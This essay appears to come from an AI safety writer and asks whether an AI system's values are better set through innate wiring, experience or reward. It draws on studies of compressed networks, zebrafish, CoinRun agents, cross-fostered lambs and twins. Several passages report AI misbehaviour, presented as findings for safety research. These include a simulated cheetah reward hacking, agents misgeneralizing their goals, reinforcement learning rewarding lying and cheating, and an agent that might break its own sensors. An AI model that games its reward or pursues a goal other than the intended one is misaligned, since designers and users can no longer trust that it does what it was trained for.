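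The experiment that bears most on AI safety used a simulated cheetah, rewarded for running fast and penalized for using force. Ordinary networks often found odd ways to score well, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding along on their backs. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward without doing what its designers intended. Networks with compressed wiring ran normally from the first attempt onward, even though the reward was the same and the compression was only 4.9-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues then made gravity 50% stronger. The compressed networks ran badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, while direct copies of the uncompressed networks took much longer because they had to unlearn these odd movements.

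This result comes from a few training runs in one simulated body, so it may not hold elsewhere. Compression also favours whatever is simple to describe. For the cheetah that happened to be ordinary running, but for an AI assistant it might be flattery, as Pepin Lehalleur's group worries, and compression would then preserve the wrong behaviour.

The algorithm isn't a realistic model of evolution either, because training the large network changes the genome directly, as if a blacksmith's children inherited his muscles. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the net effect is similar to that of Darwinian evolution.

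Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed that shortcut. They scored each network after brief training, but its offspring inherited its weights from before training, with some random changes. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network was no better than an untrained one at balancing a pole, and both dropped it within about seven steps on average. On a second task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, the evolved networks also did badly until they trained, but then needed only 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network that hadn't evolved.

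So wiring can give a network an ability at birth or make it quick to learn one, without necessarily doing both. A designer could use innate wiring for either purpose. But Midler and Vazquez tested learning speed on the same task they had evolved the networks to do, and each network passed on all its weights, so there was no bottleneck. The journal *eLife* rated their evidence "incomplete".

The small network can itself learn from a curriculum. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network this way to generate the connections between the modules of a larger network, which had to remember a string of ones and zeros. The larger network first had to remember the last two digits. Once it was right more than 98% of the time, it gained another module and had to remember three, and so on. The number of trainable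 parameters stayed almost constant as the task got harder, but grew steadily when the researchers trained the connections directly. With small modules, the generated connections also withstood random damage better. Hamidi and colleagues compare training the small network to evolution and training the larger one to a lifetime. Even on the wiring view, then, a designer might use a curriculum to find good wiring.

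### Fish that developed without neural activity

All of these networks got their wiring from some kind of training, but an experiment on zebrafish tested whether a real brain can wire itself without learning. Six days after fertilisation, a zebrafish larva that sees its surroundings move will turn and swim in the same direction, which keeps it in place in a stream. To do this, it has to detect motion, work out its direction, add up the evidence over a few seconds and control its tail.

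Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, first raised larvae in complete darkness. When these fish saw moving stripes for the first time, 94% of their turns on the first trial were in the correct direction. Over the whole test they averaged about 95%, compared with 97% for normal fish.

However, a brain in the dark is still active, and that activity could shape its circuits, as retinal waves might in mammals. The researchers therefore kept other larvae in tricaine, a drug that stops neurons from firing, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the test on day six. The treatment began before spontaneous activity normally starts and continued while the fish's visual circuits formed. As soon as the fish came out of the drug, they could swim, and they swam more when they saw stripes move. At first only 55% of their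 turns were correct, barely better than chance. This rose to 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day, even though the researchers kept the fish in the dark from the time they left the drug until the test.

The improvement might mean that the drug was wearing off or that the brain was learning quickly. To find out which, Barabási and colleagues recorded neurons across the brains of three fish as they woke for the first time. If the circuits had been learning, cells should have responded to any motion at first and only later preferred one direction. Instead, the preference for a direction appeared at the same time as the response to motion. Normal fish showed the same pattern after a single hour in the drug, though they recovered in about 45 minutes on average instead of 90.

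The fish did not recover fully and never swam more than half as often as normal ones. This may be because of physical damage, since many had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, or because the circuits that time swimming need activity to mature. The drug also blocks only one kind of signal. Neurons still spontaneously released small amounts of neurotransmitter, and the researchers think such signals were probably essential. They also accept that an animal out in the world needs experience to calibrate and maintain its circuits, and to learn whatever evolution couldn't anticipate. The fish raised in the dark did get slightly better over their first few trials.

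Other zebrafish studies also support this view. *Retina-derived signals control pace of neurogenesis in visual brain areas* describes larvae without the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. When the experimenters used light to activate the neurons that normally detect prey, four of seven of these larvae made the hunting turn, compared with five of seven normal ones. A 2018 review by Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity*, concludes that the basic pattern of connections in the fish's main visual area forms without input from the eyes, while visual experience affects the fine structure.

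### Training networks on the retina's own activity

There is also evidence that spontaneous activity could teach a visual system something useful. The model by Albert and colleagues learned to detect edges from simulated waves, and researchers have since tested whether such training helps with real images. Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, trained an image network on about 60,000 frames of waves they had recorded in the retinas of newborn mice. The network learned to produce similar codes for consecutive frames and different codes for frames from separate waves. They then froze the network and trained only a final layer to label photographs.

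The network pretrained on the waves was much better than a random network at recognising a picture that had moved to another position, and slightly better at sorting photographs into categories or recognising pictures whose colours had changed. Scrambling the pixels within each frame removed much of the benefit on the shifted pictures. Scrambling the order of the frames made the network worse than one with no pretraining. The smooth movement of the waves therefore carries information that a learner can use, and not just any activity of similar strength would work. Simulated waves worked about as well as real ones.

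One weakness of this evidence is that the wiring of these networks is already suited to images, because it makes them process small neighbouring patches and treat every part of an image alike. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, used transformers, whose wiring is much less specialised for images. After training on up to 160,000 frames of simulated waves, the early layers had become sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, and each successive layer took in a wider area of the image. Newborn visual systems have the same three features, which the untrained transformers lacked.

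Pandey and colleagues conclude that learning from prenatal activity can largely explain how the visual system gets its structure. That is too strong, because their experiment shows that such activity is enough for one artificial learner but does not show that brains depend on it. *ReWaRD* (2023), a similar project, points out that pretraining on other kinds of artificial image also helps networks. If pretraining on simulated prenatal activity helps a network process photographs, that is therefore only weak evidence that evolution shaped prenatal activity to train the visual system.

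The fish experiment shows that one behaviour can develop without neural firing, but a brain might still use information in the activity when it is available. This seems especially plausible for mammals, which have many more neurons to connect and are helpless for longer. Ligeralde and colleagues cite mammal experiments in which disturbing the waves affected how the eyes connect to the brain. Barabási and colleagues reply that such experiments usually silence one source of input while others remain active, so the damage may come from competition between the inputs. In kittens, for example, closing one eye lets the other take over its share of the visual cortex, but closing both leaves the cortex surprisingly normal.

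To test whether a brain learns from the pattern in the waves, experimenters would have to change the pattern without changing the total activity, then check whether the wiring changed to match. Ligeralde and colleagues did this to an artificial network by scrambling the frames. If activity only kept neurons alive and growing, any pattern would work, and the waves would not be a model for a curriculum.

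### Building values into the starting weights

If most innate competence comes from wiring, a designer might try to put values into an AI system's initial weights or architecture and leave experience to calibrate them. For example, the system would start out honest, and later training would teach it things like which jokes people take literally. This might be attractive for a system that continues to learn, because nobody would have to arrange the right early experiences for each new copy.

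Developers also have an advantage over evolution because they can copy every weight of a network instead of compressing it into a genome. Each copy of a language model starts out with everything its training gave it, so in this sense developers already produce systems with innate values, though those values came from training. Zador himself describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. A designer who evolved networks for honesty would need a score for honesty, and one who compressed an honest network would need an honest network to begin with. Nobody knows how to write such weights by hand. For a designer, then, innate wiring mostly changes when data and reward shape a network's values.

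Nobody has yet shown that wiring can specify anything as abstract as a value, partly because the experiments measured abilities, such as reading digits, playing video games or following stripes. In the fish's tank, a reflex to turn with the stripes and a desire to stay in one place would produce the same turns. To find out whether a deer mouse wants a burrow or digs by reflex, someone could give it a finished burrow of the right shape and see whether it moved in or started digging, but Zador doesn't report a test like this. Increasing gravity for the simulated cheetah tested whether it could still run, not what it was trying to achieve.

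The closest example of an innate value in this literature is the rat's fear of fox odour, which affects what the rat avoids without any learning. Dedicated cells in the nose detect the odour, so genes can connect those cells to avoidance. The digit network has a similar advantage, because its designers decided in advance which output neuron stands for which digit. Honesty has no dedicated sensory cells or pre-assigned neuron, so Turner's argument about the concept of death applies to wiring as much as to reward.

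The argument doesn't cover wiring that builds the concept itself, though, instead of leaving it to learning. The concept's location would then be fixed, and the wiring could connect it to whatever the system does. A genome may be too small to hold many such concepts, but a copy of a trained network isn't. The experiments so far don't show whether a system's goals would survive compression along with its abilities. Researchers could test this on a small scale by training an agent to pursue a known goal, compressing it as Shuvaev and colleagues did, and checking what the new agent pursues in situations that neither agent has met.

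## Can experience install a value, and is it a cheaper specification than reward?

Innate wiring leaves much for a learner to pick up, and a designer can steer that learning through experience or through reward. A genome needs little information to bias a newborn's gaze towards faces, but a reward for seeing faces could be just as short, so the bias is not clear evidence that experience takes less to specify than reward.

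### A face detector for forty bits

Suppose a genome has to describe a crude detector that responds to two dark blobs above a third. Ten coarse settings might be enough, with two for the position of each blob and one each for the size of the blobs, how dark they are, the scale of the whole pattern, and how far an image can differ from the pattern and still trigger the detector. If each setting can take 16 values, it needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the detector needs 40 bits. All these numbers are illustrative.

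A recogniser that can tell one person from another takes far more bits to specify. If it is a network with a million connections at 8 bits each, listing them takes 8 million bits. The genome could compress this, but at the 322-fold compression that Shuvaev's team reached with handwritten digits, it would still need about 25,000 bits, more than 600 times as many as the detector.

The detector has no effect until the genome connects it to something. If there are 64 places it could send its signal and 16 possible strengths, a connection costs 6 + 4 = 10 bits. That gives three options:

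| What the detector drives | Total cost | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The eye muscles, as a reflex | 50 bits | Which sights the infant learns from |
| A reward signal | 50 bits | Which actions the infant repeats |
| Both | 60 bits | Both |

Both infants see a lot of faces and learn to tell them apart, but the one with the reward also starts to want company. The infant with only the reflex could come to want company too if the people it looks at also feed it, but that want would come from the reward for milk.

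In both cases the remaining 8 million bits come from the infant's surroundings. Infants see about 270 hours of faces by the age of three months, which is nearly a million seconds, so they would have to gain about eight useful bits per second, a tiny fraction of what reaches their eyes. This works only because most things with two dark blobs above a third in the places where babies live are faces. An infant raised among bowling balls would become an expert on them if it had the reflex, and might become fond of them if it had the reward. The mover-event detector for hands depended on ordinary homes in the same way.

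A dependable environment therefore simplifies the specification by allowing the detector to be crude. This doesn't favour experience over reward, because both can use the same detector in the same environment.

### When the designer has to build the nursery

Evolutionary psychologists have long argued that a genome leaves out whatever its surroundings reliably supply, much as the genes for lungs rely on there being air. Evolution didn't have to create gravity or air, but neither adapted to suit the genome. A designer can change the environment to suit the system, but may also have to supply it.

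The amount of information needed to specify a value through experience depends on where the environment comes from. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program builds each level from a seed, a number that determines the whole level. Once the program exists, specifying one level out of 100,000 takes only 17 bits. The program itself takes many more. If it had 1,000 lines of 40 characters, at 8 bits per character, it would take 320,000 bits, while the reward rule, a fixed amount for collecting the coin, needs about one line.

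By this count, the reward takes much less to specify than the environment. But the reward fits on one line only because the game program already tracks the coin's position. No program tracks honesty in the real world, so a programmer who wanted to reward honesty would first have to write something that detects it. The environment is therefore a hidden part of the specification for rewards as well as for data.

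A designer can specify some existing environments in one sentence, such as "train on the text of the internet". But this includes text by liars as well as honest people, and saying which parts to leave out makes the specification longer. A purpose-built upbringing also takes people's time. The 2,000 hours of conversation that Byrnes imagines would come to 18 million words at 150 words per minute. Nobody would need to describe those words in advance, but people would have to find the time to say them.

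The right reward function might also be short. Byrnes suggests in *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay, that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. At 320 bits per line, 300 lines would take 96,000 bits, less than 1/60,000 of the human genome. Some lines might rely on crude detectors, such as one for the sound of a human voice, but Byrnes thinks these don't have to be perfect. In *Social drives 1* he estimates that humans probably have dozens of innate drives.

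But a short specification can be hard to find. Nobody knows how to write the lines of code that Byrnes has in mind. Experience might have an advantage here that the bit count doesn't measure. People can often tell whether someone is being honest in a particular situation without being able to define honesty, so they may find it easier to choose good examples than to write a good rule. However, a set of examples, like a reward, can fit more than one goal.

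### One reward, several goals

The infant with the face reward might come to want faces, or patterns of three dark blobs, or its mother. All of these would bring the same reward in a normal home, so the reward can't determine which one the infant ends up valuing.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent dodged enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

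Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in every training level. The agent learned whichever was easier for a network of its kind, which was apparently moving right. If we judge a learner's values by what it does when circumstances change, this agent valued getting to the right.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, describes a rerun with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of the levels, but an agent can run into a coin by accident. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the researchers thought the difference of 3.63 points could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also watched the trained agent run straight past the coin.

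Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the same reward rule, varying the share of levels that had the coin in a random place. Changing 2% of levels, or 2,000 in every 100,000, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and changing more levels helped further.

This is good evidence that experience affects what a learner comes to value. A small change to the training levels, which a programmer could make in a line or two of code, gave the agent a different goal. But moving the coin would not have made the agent pursue it if the coin had earned no reward. The changed levels ruled out one of the goals that fitted the reward and left the agent with another.

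It is less clear how much variety a designer needs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a version of CoinRun in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the resulting agent went for coins wherever they were. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze game in which a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and at test time the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, the mouse's performance improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

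Two more of their experiments show other ways a goal can go wrong. In one, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might not have known either. In the other, the agent opened chests with keys and was rewarded only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. Similarly, a person who has long needed money may keep saving it after the need has passed.

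A single agent can learn two goals at once. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, and kept moving right. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to judge its plans with something like the critic, so measuring what such a system does by habit might reveal a different goal from the one that guides its plans.

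These were small networks in simple games, and they had stopped learning before the test. Byrnes thinks goal misgeneralization matters less for a system that keeps learning, since an agent that ran past the coin would miss the reward and adjust. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for things the system avoids trying, like the addictive drug.

The CoinRun repair was also unusually easy to find, because Langosco and colleagues knew that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. They had arranged the levels to make that possible. A designer who wants honesty does not know in advance what the agent might confuse it with. Some training methods pick out useful levels automatically, by estimating how much better the agent could have done on each, but they still need a score that separates right behaviour from wrong.

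### What a system does with its data

The agents in these games learned from reward, so the data could only help determine what the reward attached to. Data can play a larger role in some systems because of how they learn.

Scott Viteri, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training data and procedure shape a capable AI system more than its hardware and architecture do. He thinks that successful minds tend to form similar concepts, and that because values consist of concepts, they may converge too. If octopuses built a civilisation that could produce AI, he would expect them to have reasonably human values, since they would have needed to cooperate on a huge scale. He doesn't rely on this for safety, because he expects AI systems to become dangerous before they become wise.

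In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes objects that an environment isn't training data until someone specifies how events in it become errors or rewards. A program could wander around a family home until it finds a chess set, then play chess against itself for ten years. It would have the same house and loving parents as a child would, but it would learn only which chess positions are good.

A system that learns to predict video of the home would do better, but Byrnes thinks its childhood would still be very odd. It would learn that people say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry. If the designers gave it a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger wouldn't help it predict what it sees and hears.

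Viteri thinks the designer needs to add only a little to supply what is missing. He describes a language model that receives observations, writes a summary of its state, and chooses an action. It would be trained only to predict the next observation, and he hopes it would learn to act in ways that make its surroundings more predictable. Another commenter asks whether the easiest way to do that would be to break its own sensors. Viteri accepts that he could be wrong about how such a system would behave, and nobody has built it. Byrnes and Viteri therefore disagree partly about how much a designer can leave out, and Byrnes's examples suggest that the learning rule matters at least as much to the specification as the home does.

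The learning rule in language model pretraining suits the data view very well. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in that place. Byrnes describes this in *Foom & Doom 2* as the magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. Observations don't turn into behaviour this directly in people. Someone who watches a friend wave can learn to predict what the wave will look like, but to wave back they have to send commands to their own arm, and seeing the friend's arm doesn't supply those.

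If the training text contains a lot of patient, honest writing, the model will produce patient, honest writing in similar contexts. Byrnes thinks the model also acquires human-like desires and habits, because these produce the behaviour. Although he is the strongest critic of specifying values through experience, he accepts that data can specify something close to values for this kind of system.

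He illustrates the point with a difficult maths proof, using numbers that he admits are guesses. An untrained model might produce the correct proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. After pretraining this rises to 0.1%, after training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. In bits, the three steps are:

- log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156
- log₂(0.01 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 3.3
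- log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.9

Pretraining would then account for about 95% of the total, slightly less than the 99% of a model's competent behaviour that he attributes to imitation elsewhere in the essay. These guesses could be far off without changing the main point, that later training mostly selects among things the model can already do.

It is more doubtful that this gives the model a value. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about the largest island in Indonesia, it may add more trivia questions, and given the start of a scam letter, it will probably continue the scam. Pretraining teaches it to imitate many characters, some honest and some not, and post-training then makes some of them more likely. Byrnes also points out that models sometimes generalise in ways that people wouldn't, and that much of their training text is fiction or raw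 data rather than a record of how people behaved.

Byrnes hasn't changed his mind about the models of 2026, and in July he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* exempts today's language models from its warning because they don't mainly choose their actions through reinforcement learning and search. But he thinks training on checkable problems selects for success by any means, including lying and cheating, and that enough of it would end the influence of pretraining text on a model's behavior. A designer who relied on pretraining for a model's values would then depend on how well those values survive later training, which researchers have begun to test.

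A brain-like reinforcement learner gets much less from the same data. Byrnes asks us to imagine seeing a man in a queue. We learn that he wants something, that people in this queue get ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds them standing there. Someone without social drives learns all this too, and will join the queue if they already want ice cream, but seeing the man there doesn't make them want it. Most people also feel a little of what others seem to feel, or want to fit in, and Byrnes thinks these reactions come from innate drives.

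A thousand videos of honest dealing could therefore teach an imitation-trained system to deal honestly. A brain-like system would instead learn from them what honesty looks like and how people react to it, which it could also use to deceive people. To make that system value honesty, the designer would need a reward that can attach to the concept. The videos would still help by ensuring that the concept existed before the reward arrived, as in Turner's story about diamonds.

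In practice, future systems may combine imitation and reward learning. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, writes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that if AI developers return to systems like MuZero, they will probably use language models as components. A system that learned first by imitation and then from reward would have human-like habits that the reward could strengthen or weaken. Byrnes would presumably reply that the reward will eventually override those habits, while Greenblatt expects many of today's safety techniques to carry over.

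### Do people imitate because they want to?

Children grow up speaking their parents' language and often sharing their religion. Byrnes claims that people imitate each other because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it, and that this desire always comes ultimately from reward. If children instead absorb values from other people as directly as a language model absorbs text, even a brain-like system might get its values from the people around it.

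His best argument is that people are choosy about whom they copy, whereas a system that turned observations straight into behaviour would copy everyone. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. You might also copy someone simply because they have shown you how to get something you already wanted, such as an apple from a cupboard.

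*Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) suggests that people prefer to copy those whose reward functions seem similar to their own, which makes sense because what worked for someone with the same tastes will probably work for them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues on philosophical grounds that approval and disapproval have served as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is partly how norms spread. Both papers fit Byrnes's view, though neither rules out that people also copy without any reward.

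One objection is that children seem to pick up a lot from immersion in a culture, without choosing to. Some psychologists think children even learn that objects continue to exist when out of sight partly by growing up among adults who take it for granted. Byrnes doubts this, because newly hatched chicks that have never met another animal behave as if they understand it. The example also concerns knowledge. Byrnes agrees that people learn facts without being rewarded for it, but he disputes that kindness could come from immersion. He says there is no culture where people are honest because it has never occurred to them to lie, so people must choose honesty according to what they want.

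This reply is weaker than it looks, because a child in a very honest village can know that lying is possible and still dislike the idea. The child's choice to be honest doesn't show whether that dislike came from rewards or from living among people who felt the same way.

Heyes's account of how imitation develops creates another difficulty. She thinks infants learn to imitate by forming associations, for example between making an expression and seeing it when an adult copies them. On this account, seeing an action comes to prompt the same action through ordinary learning, without any prior wish to copy. Byrnes could accept that this explains how people are *able* to imitate and still say that reward determines when they do. He has argued that a module that made a person automatically repeat whatever she heard would hinder her understanding. If Alice hears Bob say something silly, she is better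 off asking him what he means than repeating it.

Another objection is theoretical. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* describes an idealised agent that learns which patterns explain its interactions with the world and acts by continuing them in its own place, which turns other people's behaviour into its own. This shows that a general learner can in principle learn to act by watching others, without being rewarded for copying. Brains may not work this way, though, and the skateboarding example suggests that they often don't.

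The claim that imitation always comes from reward is hard to test because Byrnes allows the motive to be unconscious and indirect. People who move to another part of the country often pick up the local accent without meaning to, and some would rather keep their old one. Byrnes could attribute this to an innate drive to fit in. To count against him, an experiment would have to find people copying something that no plausible drive would favour, and there are many plausible drives.

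The narrower claim that reward strongly influences whom people copy is much better supported, and his argument against relying on upbringing may need only that. Under this claim, experience still supplies the content, just as a songbird has an innate rule for learning but gets its song from a tutor.

Experience might also produce concern for others from a purely selfish reward. A child learns that her own pain is bad. Other people's pain resembles hers in some ways, so her brain might come to treat it as bad too. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes calls this argument obviously flawed and compares it to confusing tofu with feta. The two are similar in some ways, but someone who enjoys feta will soon notice that tofu tastes different.

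The CoinRun agent learned to pursue the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin, but only because the coin was at that end in every training level. A child, by contrast, experiences the difference between her own pain and someone else's every day, because only her own hurts. For her concern about her own pain to extend to other people's and last, something would have to keep her from learning that difference, or give her a separate reason to care when others are hurt.

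## Do the effects of early experience last?

The CoinRun agents had stopped learning before their test, but animals learn all their lives. Byrnes expects continual learning to override most of the effects of a brain-like system's childhood. A designer who relies on early experience needs its effects to last through later experience. One of the best animal tests of whether they do used lambs raised with goats.

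### Lambs with goat mothers

Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep. Biologists also used this method, called cross-fostering, with the burrowing deer mice. Goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. The young lived in groups of both species, so they also knew their own kind.

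As adults, the males strongly preferred females of their foster mother's species as company and as mates. Females showed the same preferences more weakly. Faces mattered to both sexes, and Kendrick suggests that a male uses his mother's face as a model of what a mate should look like.

The researchers then moved the animals into flocks of their own species for three years. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), a fuller account, reports that the males' preferences hardly changed. Within one to two years the females would mate only with their own species, although they kept some interest in the company of females of the other species.

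This preference comes closer to a lasting value than anything the infants or songbirds acquired, because it still guides what the animal pursues after its circumstances change. A ram raised by goats still preferred them after three years among ewes. Presumably his genes supplied the drive to find company and mates, and his upbringing determined which species he sought. The young animals played and groomed like their foster species, but they fought, climbed, browsed and called like their own.

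The effects of the same upbringing lasted much better in males than in females, so how well they lasted depended on the learner as well as the experience. Hormones in adulthood don't seem to explain the difference. Males that the researchers castrated within two days of birth and later gave testosterone for a short time had the same mating preferences as other males. The researchers think sex hormones shape the brain before or soon after birth.

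A simpler explanation may be that a ram that doesn't court ewes never finds out whether he would have enjoyed it, like a person who avoids an addictive drug. Rams would court a ewe in the same flock whether or not she showed any interest, so her preference would be tested by experience.

An earlier experiment with the same two species found a much less permanent effect. Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, separated 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers at birth and bottle-fed them. Fifteen lambs each lived with a kid, and the other animals lived in pairs of their own species. When the animals were about eight months old, the researchers released each one into a field with a pen of rams at one end and a pen of male goats at the other. Lambs that had lived with a kid behaved like goats that had lived with goats, and kids that had lived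 with a lamb behaved like sheep. All the animals then joined herds of their own kind, and 60 to 90 days later the mixed pairs' preference had reversed.

These animals were male too, so their sex can't explain the difference. But they grew up with a companion and no mother, and the test measured only whose company they sought. Kendrick and his colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the bond between a mother and her son, which would fit both results. The field measurements were also a little noisy. Three of the eleven sheep that had never met a goat preferred the goats anyway, perhaps because the goats called and paced along the fence while the sheep mostly ignored visitors.

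### Children who left the institutions

Researchers can't assign human babies to mothers at random, but the Bucharest Early Intervention Project came close. It began in 2001 with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, from all six of the city's institutions for abandoned or orphaned young children. In many such institutions, a few staff look after a large number of children, who spend long periods alone. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the investigators drew names from a hat to decide which half of the children would move to foster families. The investigators had found and trained these families. The other half stayed in the usual care, and 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

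The benefits of foster care were still visible many years later. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports one of these benefits at age 16, and *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports more typical electrical brain activity after 12 years. The trial ended when the children were four and a half, and local authorities then took over the foster care. But a child who stays with a good foster family continues to benefit, so a difference at 16 may be due as much to later care as to early care.

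The age at which a child moved also seems to have mattered. In 2007 Charles Nelson and his colleagues reported that children who went to foster families before about the age of two gained the most in measured intelligence. They added that the results might instead mean that moving earlier was better, with no sharp cut-off. Random assignment decided who moved but not at what age, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the total amount of neglect.

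The trial has other limits. The investigators had promised not to interfere with the children in usual care, and many of those children later left the institutions, which probably makes foster care look less effective than it was. By about age 12, children in the trial had spent anywhere from 4% to 100% of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Some of the 68 foster children also changed homes, as *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* reports that 89 of the original 136 children took part in a follow-up at about age 18. A review, *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, found some concerns about bias in all six of the trial reports it assessed.

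The trial compared severe neglect with ordinary family life. It is good evidence that a very bad start does harm for years and that a better home repairs part of it. But irritability, intelligence and brain activity aren't values, and a designer would also want to know whether people with different but decent upbringings end up wanting different things.

### What twins and adopted siblings have in common

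Twin studies address this more directly. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin share their home to the same extent, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. Researchers measure the resemblance as a correlation, which is 0 when twins are no more alike than strangers and 1 when they match perfectly. The simplest version of the calculation is:

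share due to genes = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

share due to the family = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

If identical twins correlate at 0.48 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.26, then genes account for 0.44 of the differences between people, the family that the twins share for 0.04, and everything else for 0.52. These numbers are made up but fairly typical of adult personality. In 2015, Polderman and colleagues pooled 50 years of twin studies, covering traits of every kind, and found that on average genes accounted for about half of the differences and the shared family for about a sixth. Adoption studies find that unrelated children who grow up in one home are hardly more alike in personality as adults than strangers are.

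Genes account for more of the variation in several traits, including intelligence, as people get older. This fits Byrnes's view that people gradually settle into whatever suits them. A girl who would love sailing can't find that out until someone takes her to a lake, and by adulthood she has had more chances to try it.

These findings are a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a careful upbringing will permanently set a person's character. But they are easy to misread, because the shares describe differences between the people in the study, who mostly had similar childhoods. Adoption agencies screen families, and few parents who volunteer for research deprive their children as severely as the Bucharest institutions did. If every home in the sample is good enough, differences between homes will explain little, even if a terrible home would do great harm.

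The same is true of culture. If every parent in a village were equally strict about honesty, upbringing would explain none of the differences in honesty between the villagers, even if it were the only reason they were honest. Twins nearly always grow up in the same country and decade, speaking the same language, so a twin study can't detect how these affected them both. Even within one country, the family matters more for some things close to values, such as which religion people belong to.

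Experience as a whole can still matter a lot when the family's share is small. More than half of the differences in the example came from neither genes nor the family. Some of that is measurement error, and some is experience the twins didn't share, such as different friends or an illness. Parents can't plan most of these experiences, but a developer who controls everything a system encounters could.

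The designer of an AI system can also choose an upbringing far outside the range that twin studies sample, so the studies can't show how much an unusual upbringing could achieve. They do suggest that the ordinary choices good parents agonise over have little effect on adult personality, at least in a learner that is free to leave home.

### Critical periods and the order of training

Neural networks allow cleaner experiments. In 2017 Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported that image networks have something like the critical periods of young animals, in which a temporary lack of normal input does lasting damage. They first trained networks on blurred pictures, to imitate cataracts in a kitten or a baby, and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never fully caught up. Showing the pictures upside down for a while did no lasting harm, which suggests that the damage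 came from missing fine detail rather than from unusual input in general.

By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that networks benefited from starting with blurred, nearly grey images. But their images sharpened gradually, and when they used this schedule as a warm-up, it took up only the first 30% of training. A blurred start may help a network if it is short but harm it if it is long.

More recent work shows that the same example can help or hinder a network depending on when in training it appears. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of various animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The researchers measured how much the example "dog" helped the network with other examples at each point in training. At first, "dog"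 helped it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, "dog" got in the way, because the network was learning that a sparrow isn't a mammal.

Lee and colleagues also retrained the network while leaving examples out for short periods. Leaving an example out did the most damage in the period when its influence, by their measure, was greatest. They found similar sudden changes in influence in language models, at known stages of training. This shows that there is a right time to train on an example, though a network that misses it may still make up for it later.

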